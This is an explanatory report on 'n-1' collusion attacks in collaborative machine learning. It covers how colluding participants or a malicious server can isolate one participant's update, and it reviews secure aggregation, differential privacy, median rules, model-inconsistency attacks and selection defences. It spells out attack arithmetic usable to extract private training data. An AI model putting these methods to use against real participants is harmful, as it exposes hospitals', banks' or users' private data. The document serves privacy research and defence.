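# N-1 attacks in collaborative learning: how colluding participants can expose one participant's training data

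## Collaborative training and the coalition of all other participants

Collaborative learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model on all their data without sharing the data itself. For example, a group of hospitals may want a model trained on all their scans, but privacy law stops them from copying the scans to one place. Instead, each hospital trains the model on its own scans and shares only the resulting changes to the model, which are then combined. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) uses the term for both federated learning, in which a central server usually combines the changes, and decentralized learning, in which the parties communicate directly with one another.

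An n-1 attack (also written N-1) is an attack on one participant by all the others. If n participants train together and n-1 of them collude, the colluders can subtract their own contributions from the combined result, which leaves only the contribution of the one participant outside the group, called the honest participant. That contribution is a long list of numbers rather than the original scans or text messages, but it can still reveal a good deal about them. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* that someone who inspects a phone user's most recent contribution can sometimes learn individual words that the user typed.

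Collusion among all the other participants is worth planning for because that group can be very small. In a project with two participants, n-1 is one, so either participant can mount the attack alone. A single attacker can also pose as many participants at once.

### One round of training

H. Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced federated learning in 2016, with phones in mind. Training proceeds in rounds. A round has five steps, as Avent, Kairouz and colleagues describe it in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019):

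1. The server selects the participants for the round. If they are phones, it may consider only those that are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected participants download the current model and a training program.
3. Each participant trains the model on its own data for a short while and computes an update, meaning the gradient or the change in the model's weights that its data calls for.
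4. The server collects the updates and combines them into an aggregate, usually an average. It may drop stragglers once enough participants have reported.
5. The server applies the aggregate to the model, and the next round starts from the new version.

In the simplest case, where each update is a change in weights, the whole round comes down to one line:

new model = old model + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

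Here u₁ is the first participant's update, u₂ the second's, and so on. Many systems weight the average so that a hospital with more scans has more influence. For training on phones, Avent and colleagues give typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

Nobody in this arrangement receives anyone else's raw data. The server operator can read every message that arrives at the server in every round, and without further protection those messages are the individual updates. A participant sees only its own data, its own update, and the model at the start of each round it joins. It never sees another participant's update directly.

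Participants can subtract the old model from the new one to get the average update for the round. One curious participant among a thousand can learn little about any other individual's update from that average, but n-1 participants who pool their records can subtract their own updates from the total and recover the remaining participant's update.

The colluders need the model from both before and after the round. Hospitals that train together in every round receive both versions as part of training. A phone may join only one round, so colluding phones would need to have one of them in the next round or find another way to get the later model.

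Google trained models for its Gboard phone keyboard in this way for years but has since changed the layout. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of computing updates, and the training runs on protected server hardware. In 2024 the team had proposed a definition of federated learning based on privacy principles, without specifying which machine does which job. Research on collusion mostly assumes the older layout, in which participants share updates but keep their data.

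### Phones and institutions

Researchers divide federated learning into two settings. Cross-device training runs across very many phones or similar devices, up to ten billion according to Avent and colleagues. Cross-silo training typically runs across 2 to 100 institutions or data centres.

*Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), an interview study about real cross-silo projects, reports that the best-known production systems are cross-device. Apple, for instance, has used cross-device training for its QuickType keyboard and for speech recognition in Siri. As cross-silo examples, Daly and colleagues mention hospitals that train on medical records and banks that train fraud detectors. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes training a large language model across three laboratories of the US National Nuclear Security Administration.

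With three laboratories, only two need to collude to form the coalition of all other participants, though nothing suggests that any of them would. Institutions also tend to stay for the whole of the training, so the same coalition can isolate the honest participant's update round after round and collect far more material than a single round would provide. The deterrents here are mostly social. The partners know each other by name, can sign contracts, and have reputations to lose. It is hard to say how much protection this offers, because colluders who only pool their records afterwards leave no trace in the training.

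Training on phones differs from this in nearly every way. A round may include thousands of phones, and each will probably take part only once. At least 5% of the selected devices typically fail or drop out before the round ends. An attacker could not realistically persuade thousands of strangers to collude against one participant. A realistic attacker would instead create fake participants, which security researchers call Sybils, or run the server and control who gets into the round. Cross-device systems generally don't address devices by a fixed identity, which makes it harder to distinguish many real participants from many fake ones run by a single attacker.

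### Who is in the coalition, and how far it will go

Cryptographers classify attackers by whether they follow the protocol. *SoK* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026), a survey of ways to combine cryptography with added noise, gives the usual definitions. A semi-honest party, which many papers call "honest-but-curious", follows the protocol but tries to extract private information from what it sees. A malicious party may also deviate from the protocol, for example by manipulating its inputs. In either case, several parties may collude.

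The n-1 attack needs only semi-honest colluders, who can train properly, send genuine updates and do the subtraction privately. Malicious colluders can do more, especially if the server is malicious, because its operator could invent participants or exclude real ones. A proof of privacy against semi-honest parties does not extend to malicious ones, so it matters which of the two a paper's proof covers.

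Almost every discussion of the attack covers two protections, secure aggregation and differential privacy. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that aims to let the server compute the sum of the updates while hiding each individual update from the server's operator. Differential privacy aims to add enough random noise that the result would look almost the same with or without any one person's or participant's data. Capano and colleagues describe the cryptography as providing input confidentiality and the noise as providing output privacy. The n-1 attack works on the output, so differential privacy will probably matter more against it.

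To judge either one, a reader has to know whether the server belongs to the coalition. If three of four hospitals collude and the server's operator stays honest, the three form a client-only coalition ("client" is the usual technical term for a participant). They hold only their own updates and the successive models. If the operator joins them, they form a coalition with the server and can also read whatever the fourth hospital sends in.

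Without any protection, a coalition that includes the server doesn't need subtraction, because the operator receives the fourth hospital's update directly and can read it without help from the other three. If the operator adds random noise to the average before sending out the new model, a client-only coalition can still subtract, but it recovers only the fourth hospital's update plus noise. The noise doesn't protect the update from a coalition that includes the server, because the operator received the update before adding the noise.

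If secure aggregation works as intended, the operator holds only the sum of the participants' contributions. Both coalitions can still recover the remaining participant's contribution, but they now have to subtract their own contributions from the sum to do so.

Papers differ in which coalitions they cover, and a phrase like "secure against collusion" can hide the difference. *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2022) gives separate theorems for coalitions with and without the server, and the theorem that includes the server holds only while the number of colluding participants stays below a threshold. *Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) allows k-1 dishonest parties, where k is the number of participants in the round. These may be k-1 participants, or k-2 participants and the server, so the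 threat model includes a coalition of all participants but one only when the server is not part of it.

*VFEFL* (2025), a protocol built to withstand malicious participants, requires at least two honest ones, which rules out the n-1 attack by assumption. The assumption is reasonable, and many useful systems depend on something like it. However, such a protocol offers no guarantee to a hospital worried that all of its partners might collude.

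### Where the name comes from

The term "N-1 attack" is older than federated learning and comes from research on anonymous messaging. In 1981 the cryptographer David Chaum proposed the mix, a relay computer that forwards messages from many senders while hiding which incoming message became which outgoing one. The simplest kind waits until it has n messages, then delivers them together. An eavesdropper who follows one message into the mix sees n messages come out and can't tell which one it is.

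Serjantov, Dingledine and Syverson (2002) explain in *From a Trickle to a Flood* how an attacker can defeat a mix. The attacker intercepts the target message on its way to the mix and holds it back. He sends in his own messages until the mix delivers its batch and is empty. Then he blocks all other traffic and lets the target in, together with n-1 more of his own messages. When the mix delivers these n messages, he recognizes the n-1 he wrote, so he can identify the remaining one as the target and see where it is going.

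The attack always succeeds against this kind of mix and takes at most 2n-2 messages. Serjantov and colleagues write that it is commonly called the n-1 attack, so the name predates their paper. Danezis and Sassaman (2003) say in *Heartbeat Traffic to Counter (n-1) Attacks* that anonymity researchers had long known about the attack.

The defences that these researchers tried resemble those used in federated learning. One was to make the attack's outcome less certain. Serjantov and colleagues consider a mix that keeps back a random pool of messages each time it delivers. With a pool of 60 and a batch of 100, the attacker needs nine rounds of flooding to be 99% sure of having flushed out all the genuine messages. The attack is still possible, but it takes longer and requires sending more messages.

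Danezis and Sassaman designed a mix to detect the attack by sending anonymous messages to itself through the network. If these stop coming back, somebody may be blocking genuine traffic, so the mix adds dummy messages that the attacker can't tell from real ones. *The Loopix Anonymity System* (2017) describes a later mix network that uses looping messages to detect the same attack. In federated learning, the counterparts to these defenses are checks on who takes part and noise that the colluders cannot remove.

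Sums have the same weakness as batches. *Prio* (2017), which presents a system for computing statistics over many users' private values, warns of an attacker who prevents every honest user except one from reaching the servers. The total then contains only the attacker's own values and that user's value, so he may be able to infer part or all of it. The warning, which cites Serjantov and colleagues, covers every system of this kind whose output is exact. The attacker stands to gain more here than against a mix, because he can learn the private value itself rather than who wrote to whom.

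Byrd, Mugunthan and colleagues (2022) use the term "n-1 attack" for federated learning in *Collusion Resistant Federated Learning with Oblivious Distributed Differential Privacy*. They describe an attack in which all the other participants conspire to recover the model weights that a single honest participant computed from its own data, and they propose a protocol to prevent it. They cite none of the papers on mixes, so it isn't clear whether they borrowed the term or came up with it themselves from the number of colluding participants.

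Their version is easier to carry out than the original in one respect. An attacker on a mix has to hold back the target's message, block everyone else's and flood the batch with its own. Colluding participants are already in the round, so they only have to cooperate. If real participants won't, Byrd and colleagues note that a server can still reach n-1 by favouring compromised devices when it selects participants for the round, or by simulating fake ones.

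## Isolating one update by subtraction

Many servers don't add the average update to the old model as it stands. They first multiply it by a step size, written η, which sets how far the model moves in one round. If w_old is the model before the round and w_new the model after it, then

w_new = w_old + η · (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

The colluders have both models, and n and η are normally part of the training setup that everyone agreed on. Rearranging the line gives them the sum of all the updates. If participant n is the honest one, the others then subtract their own:

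uₙ = n · (w_new − w_old) / η − (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model has only two weights, and three hospitals compute the updates (1, 2), (3, 0) and (−1, 4). Their sum is (3, 6) and their average is (1, 2). With a step size of 1, an old model of (10, 10) becomes (11, 12). The first two hospitals take the difference between the models, (1, 2), and multiply it by three to get (3, 6). Then they subtract the sum of their own updates, (4, 2), which leaves the third hospital's update, (−1, 4). A real model may have billions of weights, but the colluders do the same simple arithmetic for each one.

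A different step size changes only the multiplier. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) uses a step size of η = 0.25 in an experiment with ten participants, so colluders there would multiply the change in the model by 40.

A single attacker can also use this subtraction, though it usually reveals less. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes a participant who saves each version of the model, takes the difference between consecutive versions and subtracts his own update, leaving the sum of everyone else's updates. *Matrix Sketching for Secure Collaborative Machine Learning* (Zhang and Wang, 2021) gives the same formula and notes that with two participants, this sum is the other participant's update.

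An honest server doesn't prevent this attack. Byrd and Polychroniadou (2020) describe it in *Differentially Private Secure Multi-Party Computation for Federated Learning in Financial Applications*, where they assume a trusted server. They compare it to employees who compute their average salary without telling each other what they earn. If all but one of them later pool their figures, they can work out the last person's salary from the average. In ordinary federated learning, the server can't withhold the average, because the participants need the new model for the next round. Secure aggregation doesn't help either, because it leaves the average unchanged.

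### Dataset sizes, momentum and compression

Real systems are rarely as simple as the formula. The algebra below for dataset sizes and momentum follows from the update rules and does not come from a published paper.

If the server weights the average by dataset size, the colluders may not know how many training examples the honest participant holds. Call that number h. Let M be the colluders' total number of examples, S the sum of their updates after multiplying each by its owner's number of examples, and A the weighted average that the server applied. Then

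honest participant's update = A + (M · A − S) / h

The colluders know everything on the right-hand side except h, which is a single number however many weights the model has. If they guess h wrong, their estimate of the update lies in the correct direction from the average, but too close to it or too far away.

The colluders may be able to find h as well. Models that read text usually keep a row of weights for each word in the vocabulary, and Melis and colleagues note that a batch of text changes only the rows for the words in it. If a colluder used a word that the honest participant didn't, the average for that word's row is S / (M + h), so the colluders can divide S by that average to get M + h. They don't know in advance which words the honest participant didn't use, but every such word gives the same total, so the right total should stand out.

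Malicious colluders have an even easier method if the server trusts the dataset sizes they report. Suppose the third hospital in the example has 200 scans and the other two claim to have one each. The weighted average is then about (−0.97, 3.97), which is almost the third hospital's update, without any subtraction.

Some servers also run the average through their own optimiser. With momentum, the server adds part of the previous round's movement to the average. If it carries over half, and the model moved by (2, 0) last time, then an average of (1, 2) moves the model by (2, 2). The colluders subtract half of the last move to recover the average, (1, 2). To do this, they need to know the fraction and have three successive models instead of two. The optimiser Adam also rescales each weight's step according to its recent changes, which makes the average harder to recover. Colluders who have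 followed the training from the start can still write one equation per weight, but it may have two solutions.

The effect of compression depends on which way the compressed data travels. If the honest participant compresses its update before sending it, the subtraction recovers the compressed update. That may be enough for an attacker, since having participants share only a fraction of their gradients did not stop the attacks that Melis and colleagues tested.

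Compressing the model before sending it to the participants is a more serious obstacle. In Zhang and Wang's method, the server multiplies the model's weight matrices by a new random matrix each round and sends out only the smaller result, called a sketch. The participants know the random matrices, so they can estimate how the real model changed, and the estimate is right on average. But in any one round, the error is much larger than the change itself, because the error grows with the size of the model's weights, while the change is only a small difference between two models. Pooling doesn't help much, since every participant receives the same sketch. Of the complications so far, this is the only one that looks like a real defence against a client-only coalition. However, Zhang and Wang's analysis covers only certain ways of estimating the gradient, and they say the method may fail against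 a malicious server.

### Working out who took part

In many systems the server picks the participants for each round at random, so the colluders also need to know which rounds included the honest participant. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) explains how they can work this out by elimination. The colluders tell each other which rounds they were in, and they know how many places each round had. In a round with four places, the honest participant was present if colluders filled only three and absent if they filled all four.

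By the end of training, the colluders know every round the honest participant joined and can isolate its update in each one, even though the server is not colluding. In the baseline system that Yıldırım and colleagues analyse, each participant adds noise to its update before sending it, so the colluders recover the noisy version. The usual privacy test is whether an attacker can tell that someone took part. These colluders already know that, so the paper instead tests whether they can tell which of two possible datasets the honest participant used.

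The colluders probably don't need to know the number of places in a round. They can average their own updates for the round and compare the result with the average the server applied. If the two match exactly, nobody else took part. If every round has at least two participants, at least one is a colluder, so the coalition sees the model at the start of each round.

### When two participants stay honest

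If the second hospital in the example refuses to collude, the first can subtract only its own update, (1, 2), from the total, (3, 6). This leaves (2, 4), the sum of the other two updates, which could be (3, 0) and (−1, 4) or any other pair with that sum.

*An Efficient and Multi-private Key Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2023) relies on this when it claims to withstand collusion between the server and up to n-2 participants. *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) gives the same threshold, stating that in a group of m, only a coalition of m-1 can recover the last member's gradient. The group in that system is a shard, a subset of the participants, so m-1 may be far fewer than everyone else in the project.

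One more honest participant is a real improvement, but I would not call a sum of two updates private.

*Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) reports reconstructing about 30% of the images from updates averaged over four participants. This result assumes that the attacker knew how many images of each kind every participant held, and the attack recovered fewer images as the number of participants grew.

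Random selection can also undo the protection. Suppose a project has ten participants, two of them honest, and selects four at random each round. In about 53% of rounds, exactly one honest participant is selected, and the eight colluders can then isolate its update. They recover the update exactly, though they may not be able to tell which of the two honest participants sent it.

### Replacing the average with a median

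Some servers replace the average with a rule that is harder for malicious participants to sabotage, such as the coordinate-wise median, which Blanco-Justicia and colleagues include in their survey. For each weight in the model, the server sorts the values that the participants submitted and takes the middle one. A median isn't a sum, so the colluders can't subtract their own updates from it to get the honest participant's update. They can still recover that update if they are willing to submit false ones. The following derivation is original to this report.

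When n is odd, the coalition has an even number of members. For every weight, half the colluders submit a value well below anything the honest participant could plausibly send, and the other half submit one well above. In sorted order there are (n-1)/2 low values, then the honest participant's value, then (n-1)/2 high values, so the median is the honest participant's value. The server therefore adds the honest participant's whole update to the model and sends the result to everyone. In the three-hospital example, the colluders submit (−100, −100) and (100, 100), and the median is (−1, 4).

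If n is even, the median is the average of the two middle values. One colluder submits a moderate value c, and the rest split evenly between submitting low and high values. The median is then halfway between c and the honest participant's value, so the colluders can recover that value by doubling the median and subtracting c.

The false values only have to lie on either side of the honest one, so they needn't be extreme enough for an outlier filter to catch. Colluders who follow the protocol learn less, because they see the honest participant's value only for weights where it happens to fall in the middle. As a defence against sabotage, the median assumes that most participants are honest, so this attack doesn't show a flaw in it. In Blanco-Justicia and colleagues' tests, the median already did badly against a coalition of 40%.

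Krum, another rule in the survey, uses only the update closest to its neighbours. If the server picks an update that no colluder sent, the colluders know it is the honest participant's, and they have the complete update.

### Training without a server

In peer-to-peer training, each participant is a node in a network and exchanges models only with its neighbours. *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) analyses a common version in which each node takes a training step on its own data, sends the resulting model to its neighbours, and then averages its model with theirs. An attacker can isolate a node's update by controlling only that node's neighbours, rather than every other participant. In one of the layouts the paper tests, every node has just four neighbours.

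The neighbours receive the node's model, but that model combines the latest update with what the node has received from others. To isolate the update, they need the model that the node had before its training step. This is the average of the models that the node and its neighbours sent out in the previous round, and if all the neighbours collude, they have all of these models. They compute the average and subtract it from the node's new model to get the exact update.

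A single curious node can do the same if it is also connected to all of the target's other neighbours, even if it doesn't know which nodes they are. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that it average different subsets of the models it received and find the subset whose average is closest to the target's next model, since one training step changes a model only slightly. The node needs only two consecutive rounds of contact to do this.

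A node with only one neighbour is even less protected. *The Privacy Power of Correlated Noise in Decentralized Learning* (Allouah, Koloskova and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neighbours hide their models with noise that cancels between them. It notes that a node's sole neighbour can subtract this noise, leaving only a smaller, independent amount to hide the node's model.

Nodes can also use secure aggregation, so that each sees only the sum of its neighbours' models. Pasquini and colleagues get around this with two attacker-controlled nodes, one connected to a group that includes the target and the other to the same group without the target. The difference between the two sums is the target's model. Two nodes can therefore isolate a model that it would take n-1 colluders to isolate in a system with a server.

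Dekker, Erkin and Conti (2023), in *Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning*, show that colluders may succeed even if they can't choose their neighbours. Suppose three colluders each learn the sum of two private values. If the first and second values add up to 7, the first and third to 13, and the second and third to 8, the values must be 6, 1 and 7. In random networks where three colluders had 15 neighbours between them, they could recover at least one neighbour's value 11.0% of the time, after an average of 8.8 sums each. Dekker and colleagues left out cases in which a colluder has exactly one honest neighbour, because the attack is then trivial. *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (2024) also treats each message as an equation, and its attacks can reconstruct data from nodes that aren't the attacker's neighbours.

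The network's layout can offer some protection. Dekker and colleagues prove that if the shortest loop in the network has length 2k, fewer than k colluders with no outside information cannot recover a value exactly from the sums, again leaving aside the trivial cases. But networks with longer loops need more rounds of training before the nodes agree on a model.

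## What secure aggregation hides and what it still reveals

An operator who can read a phone user's update can often tell which words that user typed. With secure aggregation, the operator sees only the sum of many updates. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, point out that this sum reveals only that at least one user typed a given word.

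Colluding users can narrow down who typed a word that appears in the sum, because they know which words they typed themselves. If all users but one collude and none of the colluders typed the word, the remaining user must have typed it.

### Masks that cancel

The 2017 protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues hides each update with random numbers, called masks, that cancel out when the updates are added together. Every pair of participants agrees on a random number for each weight in the model. One adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it.

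Take the first weight in the three-hospital example, where the updates were 1, 3 and −1. The protocol uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. Suppose the limit is 100, so that −1 becomes 99. The first and second hospitals agree on the mask 40, the first and third on 75, and the second and third on 22. In each pair, the lower-numbered hospital adds the mask:

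- The first hospital sends 1 + 40 + 75 = 116, which wraps around to 16.
- The second sends 3 − 40 + 22 = −15, which wraps around to 85.
- The third sends −1 − 75 − 22 = −98, which wraps around to 2.

The server adds 16, 85 and 2 to get 103, which wraps around to 3, the correct sum. Each of the three numbers looks random on its own. Real updates contain fractions, so participants first scale them up and round them.

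Each of these masks is as long as the model, so sending them between participants would take too much data. Instead, each participant publishes a public key and keeps a matching private key. Any two participants can each combine their own private key with the other's public key to get the same secret number, which nobody can work out from the public keys alone. Both then use that number as the seed for a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands it into the long list of random-looking numbers they use as a mask. With about a thousand participants and a million weights, each participant transfers only 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection.

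### Participants who drop out

If the third hospital loses its connection after the others have added their masks, the server gets 16 + 85 = 101, which wraps around to 1. The correct sum of the first two updates is 4, but the masks 75 and 22 are still in the total because the third hospital never subtracted them.

The protocol uses secret sharing to repair the sum when a participant drops out. Each participant splits its private key into shares and sends one to every other participant, encrypted so that the server can forward the shares but not read them. Any t shares are enough to rebuild the key, while fewer than t reveal nothing about it. When someone drops out, the remaining participants send the server their shares of that participant's key. The server then rebuilds the key, recomputes the masks left uncancelled and removes them from the sum.

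This creates a new problem, because the missing update may only be late. If it arrives after the server has rebuilt the key, the operator can remove the masks and read the update. A dishonest operator could also claim that a participant had dropped out.

For this reason, each participant adds a second mask that it shares with nobody, and splits the seed for this personal mask into shares as well. At the end of the round, the server must request either shares of a participant's private key, if the participant dropped out, or shares of its personal seed, if it survived. Honest participants never reveal both for the same participant. The personal mask therefore still hides an update that arrives late from a participant counted as dropped out, and the pairwise masks still hide a survivor's update.

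Recovering from dropouts is slow. In a test with 1,000 participants and 100,000 weights, the server needed about 5 seconds when nobody dropped out and almost 7 minutes when 30% did.

Participants also need fresh secrets in every round. In *Flamingo*, Ma, Woods and colleagues (2023) describe a case where participants reuse their secrets and one of them drops out of the first round but stays in the second. The server's operator learns that participant's pairwise masks in the first round and its personal mask in the second, and can then read the second update without help from colluders.

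### The guarantee when one participant is honest

Bonawitz and colleagues prove that if a semi-honest server pools everything it sees with fewer than t semi-honest participants, the coalition learns nothing about the other updates beyond their sum. The proof describes a program that receives only the coalition's own inputs and this sum, and produces a fake record of the protocol that no efficient test can distinguish from the real one. The coalition therefore can't work out anything from the real messages that it couldn't have worked out from its own inputs and the sum.

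If the coalition contains n-1 participants, the sum of the honest updates is the one honest participant's update. The program in the proof then needs that update as an input, so the theorem is still true but gives that participant no protection.

The guarantee against a malicious server doesn't protect a lone honest participant either. It requires 2t > n + c, where c is the number of colluding participants, and ensures that any sum the server learns includes at least t − c honest updates. If t = n and c = n-1, the condition holds, but the sum is guaranteed to include only one honest update. If t is smaller than n, the colluders don't need the sum, because they hold n-1 shares of both the honest participant's private key and its personal seed, enough to rebuild both and remove the masks directly.

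Bonawitz and colleagues did not claim to stop such a large coalition. They recommend setting t above two thirds of n when the server may collude with participants, which tolerates collusion by slightly under a third of the participants. With ten participants, t would be 7, up to three could collude, and every sum would include at least four honest updates.

They also prove that a client-only coalition learns nothing about the other updates, whatever the value of t. This doesn't rule out the subtraction attack, because the protocol in the proof gives the sum only to the server, and the theorem doesn't cover the new model that the server then sends to the participants.

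### Why better cryptography doesn't help

Cryptographers define the security of a protocol by comparing it with an ideal trusted party, which in this case would add up the participants' updates, announce the total and discard the individual updates. A protocol that outputs the exact total can't hide more than this party does, and n-1 colluding participants can still subtract their own updates from the total, which leaves the remaining participant's update. A new protocol may be faster or cope better with dropouts, but it can't prevent the attack as long as it reveals an exact sum to someone in the coalition.

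Zheng, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning*, say that any practical scheme that computes the sum is obviously open to this attack. They exclude it from their threat model as hardly realistic, because participants are numerous and spread over a wide area. That is a good reason to exclude it for a system of phones, but it doesn't apply to a project with three laboratories.

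The limit also applies to *VFEFL*, which uses functional encryption rather than masks and requires at least two honest participants. In functional encryption, a special key lets the server compute one chosen function of the encrypted updates and learn nothing else about them. Here the function is a weighted sum, so the coalition can subtract its own part as before.

If a protocol divides participants into groups, the coalition needs to include only the other members of the target's group. *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* recommends groups of 20 and treats collusion among the other 19 banks as a negligible risk because the groups change at random every round.

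Random groups offer much less protection in a small project. The paper's experiments simulate ten banks in two groups of five. If six of a bank's nine partners collude with the server, there is about a 12% chance in any one round that the other four members of its group are all colluders, and about a 72% chance that this happens at least once in ten rounds. If all nine partners collude, they can isolate the bank's update in every round, however the groups are drawn.

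In other protocols, including Flamingo by Ma and colleagues, each participant shares masks with only some of the others, called its neighbours. If all of a participant's neighbours collude with the server, they can remove its pairwise masks. The server receives the participant's personal mask as part of the protocol, so it can then recover the participant's update. Flamingo guards against this by choosing neighbours at random and checking that each participant still has enough of them after dropouts. If 20% of all participants collude, the chance that ten randomly chosen neighbours all do is about one in ten million, but in an N-1 attack it is certain because everyone else colludes.

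### Contradictory reports about dropouts

A malicious server can also attack the protocol by telling some participants that the target has dropped out and others that it is still connected. The first group sends shares of the target's private key, and the second sends shares of the target's personal seed. Each honest participant reveals only one of the two, as the protocol requires, but the server collects both.

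Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Lotto*, work out when this succeeds. Suppose a round has s participants and x of them collude with the server. The colluders supply x shares of each secret, so the server needs another t − x from honest participants for the key, and t − x from different honest participants for the seed. There are s − x honest participants, so the attack works if 2(t − x) ≤ s − x, which simplifies to

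x ≥ 2t − s

With ten participants and a threshold of 7, four colluders are enough. The server splits the six honest participants, including the target, into two groups of three. Each group's three shares plus the colluders' four reach the threshold. A threshold of 6 is high enough against a server acting alone, but two colluders would be enough to defeat it.

The protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues includes a consistency check against a lying server. Participants sign the list of survivors they received and reveal their shares only after seeing at least t signatures on the same list. This check fails at the same number of colluders, because the colluders can sign both lists. In the example, each false list gets three signatures from honest participants and four from colluders.

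A higher threshold makes the attack harder but also makes rounds more likely to fail, since the server can't compute the sum if fewer than t participants remain. Flamingo instead has a small group of randomly chosen participants compare signed lists and then help remove the masks. This works only if fewer than a third of the group drop out or collude. An operator who can choose a round's participants may be able to exceed such limits on purpose.

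### Comparing two rounds

The server may not need colluders if it can compute two sums that differ only by the target's update. Suppose it runs one round with all three hospitals and gets (3, 6), then runs another without the third hospital and gets (4, 2). If the first two hospitals sent the same updates both times, the difference is the third hospital's update, (−1, 4). The protocol can require each sum to cover many participants, but it doesn't limit how much two groups can overlap.

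It is difficult to get the other participants to repeat their updates, because an update depends on the model and on the data used in the round. The server has to send the same model again, and the participants have to train on the same examples. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes an attack by Maximilian Lam and colleagues that extends the idea to many rounds. The attack treats each round's sum as an equation and solves for the individual updates, using outside information about who took part.

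Lam's attack can work when the updates vary somewhat, but it doesn't suit systems where participants train on a fresh random batch each time. It also fails when each phone takes part only once. Hospitals that train on their full datasets in every round are probably more exposed, although a hospital that keeps a copy of each model could notice if the server sent the same one twice.

### Different models for different participants

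Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese found a way to isolate one participant's update in a single round, without colluding participants and without breaking the cryptography. The server sends the real model to the target and an altered one to everyone else. The altered model makes their updates zero, so the sum is the target's update. The attack works with any number of honest participants, who unknowingly play the role of colluders.

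The attack relies on the ReLU, a common component of neural networks that outputs zero whenever its input is zero or negative. If the server sets a layer's weights to zero and its biases to negative numbers, every input to the ReLU is negative and the layer always outputs zero. Small changes to the weights then have no effect on the output, so their gradients are zero whatever data the participant has. By disabling layers this way, the server can suppress almost the whole gradient, usually leaving only the bias of the last layer, a tiny part of the model that the operator can ignore.

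If participants send back trained weights rather than gradients, those who received the altered model return it unchanged. The server subtracts these n-1 identical copies from the sum to get the target's trained model. It has to repeat the attack once for each participant to isolate everyone's update.

The other participants can easily notice that their gradients are zero and refuse to continue. If they refuse, too few participants remain to reach the threshold t, and the server learns nothing. The target can't detect the attack by itself, because the model it receives is the real one.

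A version that is much harder to notice lets the server check whether a particular image is in the target's training batch. The server trains the target's copy of the model so that two chosen weights have a nonzero gradient if that image is present, and almost never otherwise. In everyone else's copy, it forces the gradients of these two weights to zero. The two weights made up about 0.0007% of the network that Pasquini and colleagues tested. In experiments on three sets of images, the attack always detected the image when it was there and was about 99% accurate overall for batches of up to 128 images. Its mistakes were false alarms, often caused by similar images. Since ordinary training also produces many zero gradients, two more are unlikely to raise suspicion.

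Pasquini and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation, as previously combined with federated learning, adds no protection against a malicious server. This is fair for systems that never check whether everyone received the same model, but the check isn't difficult. Each participant can sign the model they received, or a short fingerprint of it called a hash, and compare it with what the others signed. This may add an exchange of messages to the round.

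Pasquini and colleagues also propose making the masks depend on the model, which needs no extra messages. Each participant in a pair computes the mask from the pair's shared secret and the weights that participant received. A hash of the weights would also work. In the hospital example, the third hospital might compute the mask 75 from the real model, while the first computes 12 from the altered one. The two masks no longer cancel, so the server gets a meaningless sum.

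Both defences assume that participants can verify each other's public keys, because otherwise the server could pose as the other participants. The defences also don't suit asynchronous training, in which the server deliberately combines updates from different versions of the model. They don't stop the server from sending the same malicious model to everyone. A coalition of n-1 participants passes either check, because it can use the real model and subtract its own updates from the aggregate afterwards.

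### Thresholds for each element

The usual threshold counts every participant who sends an update, even if the update is mostly zeros. A stricter protocol could count separately for each element (a single number in the update) and reveal that element's sum only if at least t participants contributed a nonzero value.

This would block both versions of the altered-model attack as described, because the target is the only participant with a nonzero value in the elements that matter. It would also hide a word that only one phone user had typed. But the model couldn't learn from elements that few participants contribute to, such as the weights for rare words.

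The server could try to get around such a rule by making the other participants' updates very small instead of zero. Pasquini and colleagues suggest sending those participants a well-trained model, which produces small gradients, and the target an untrained one. The target's gradient should then dominate the sum, so the server would get a noisy version of it. Since a well-trained model also produces many gradients that are exactly zero, the rule would still hold back some elements.

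A coalition of n-1 participants could satisfy the rule more easily. If t is at most n-1, the colluders can meet the threshold for every element by sending nonzero values, which they later subtract.

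## Filling a round with colluders, and checking who is selected

In a small project, an agreement or a breach is enough to form a coalition of everyone except the target. Two of three banks might agree to pool their records, or an attacker might break into both. A merger can have the same effect without anyone planning it, since a bank that buys one of its two partners then holds that partner's updates as well as its own.

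The risk of an N-1 attack depends on how the server selects participants. Suppose an attacker controls 1,000 of the 100,000 phones in a system, and the server picks 100 phones at random for each round. A round then contains one colluder on average. For any honest phone in the round, the chance that the other 99 are all colluders is less than 1 in 10¹⁹⁸. But if the attacker also runs the server, he can fill 99 places with colluders, about a tenth of those he has, and give the last place to the phone he wants to expose.

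Nguyen, Thai and colleagues (2022) call this a biased selection attack in *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning*. The server otherwise follows the training protocol. It can't select only the target, because some secure aggregation protocols need several participants to exchange messages. It therefore also selects colluders, who may be Sybils, and subtracts their updates from the sum.

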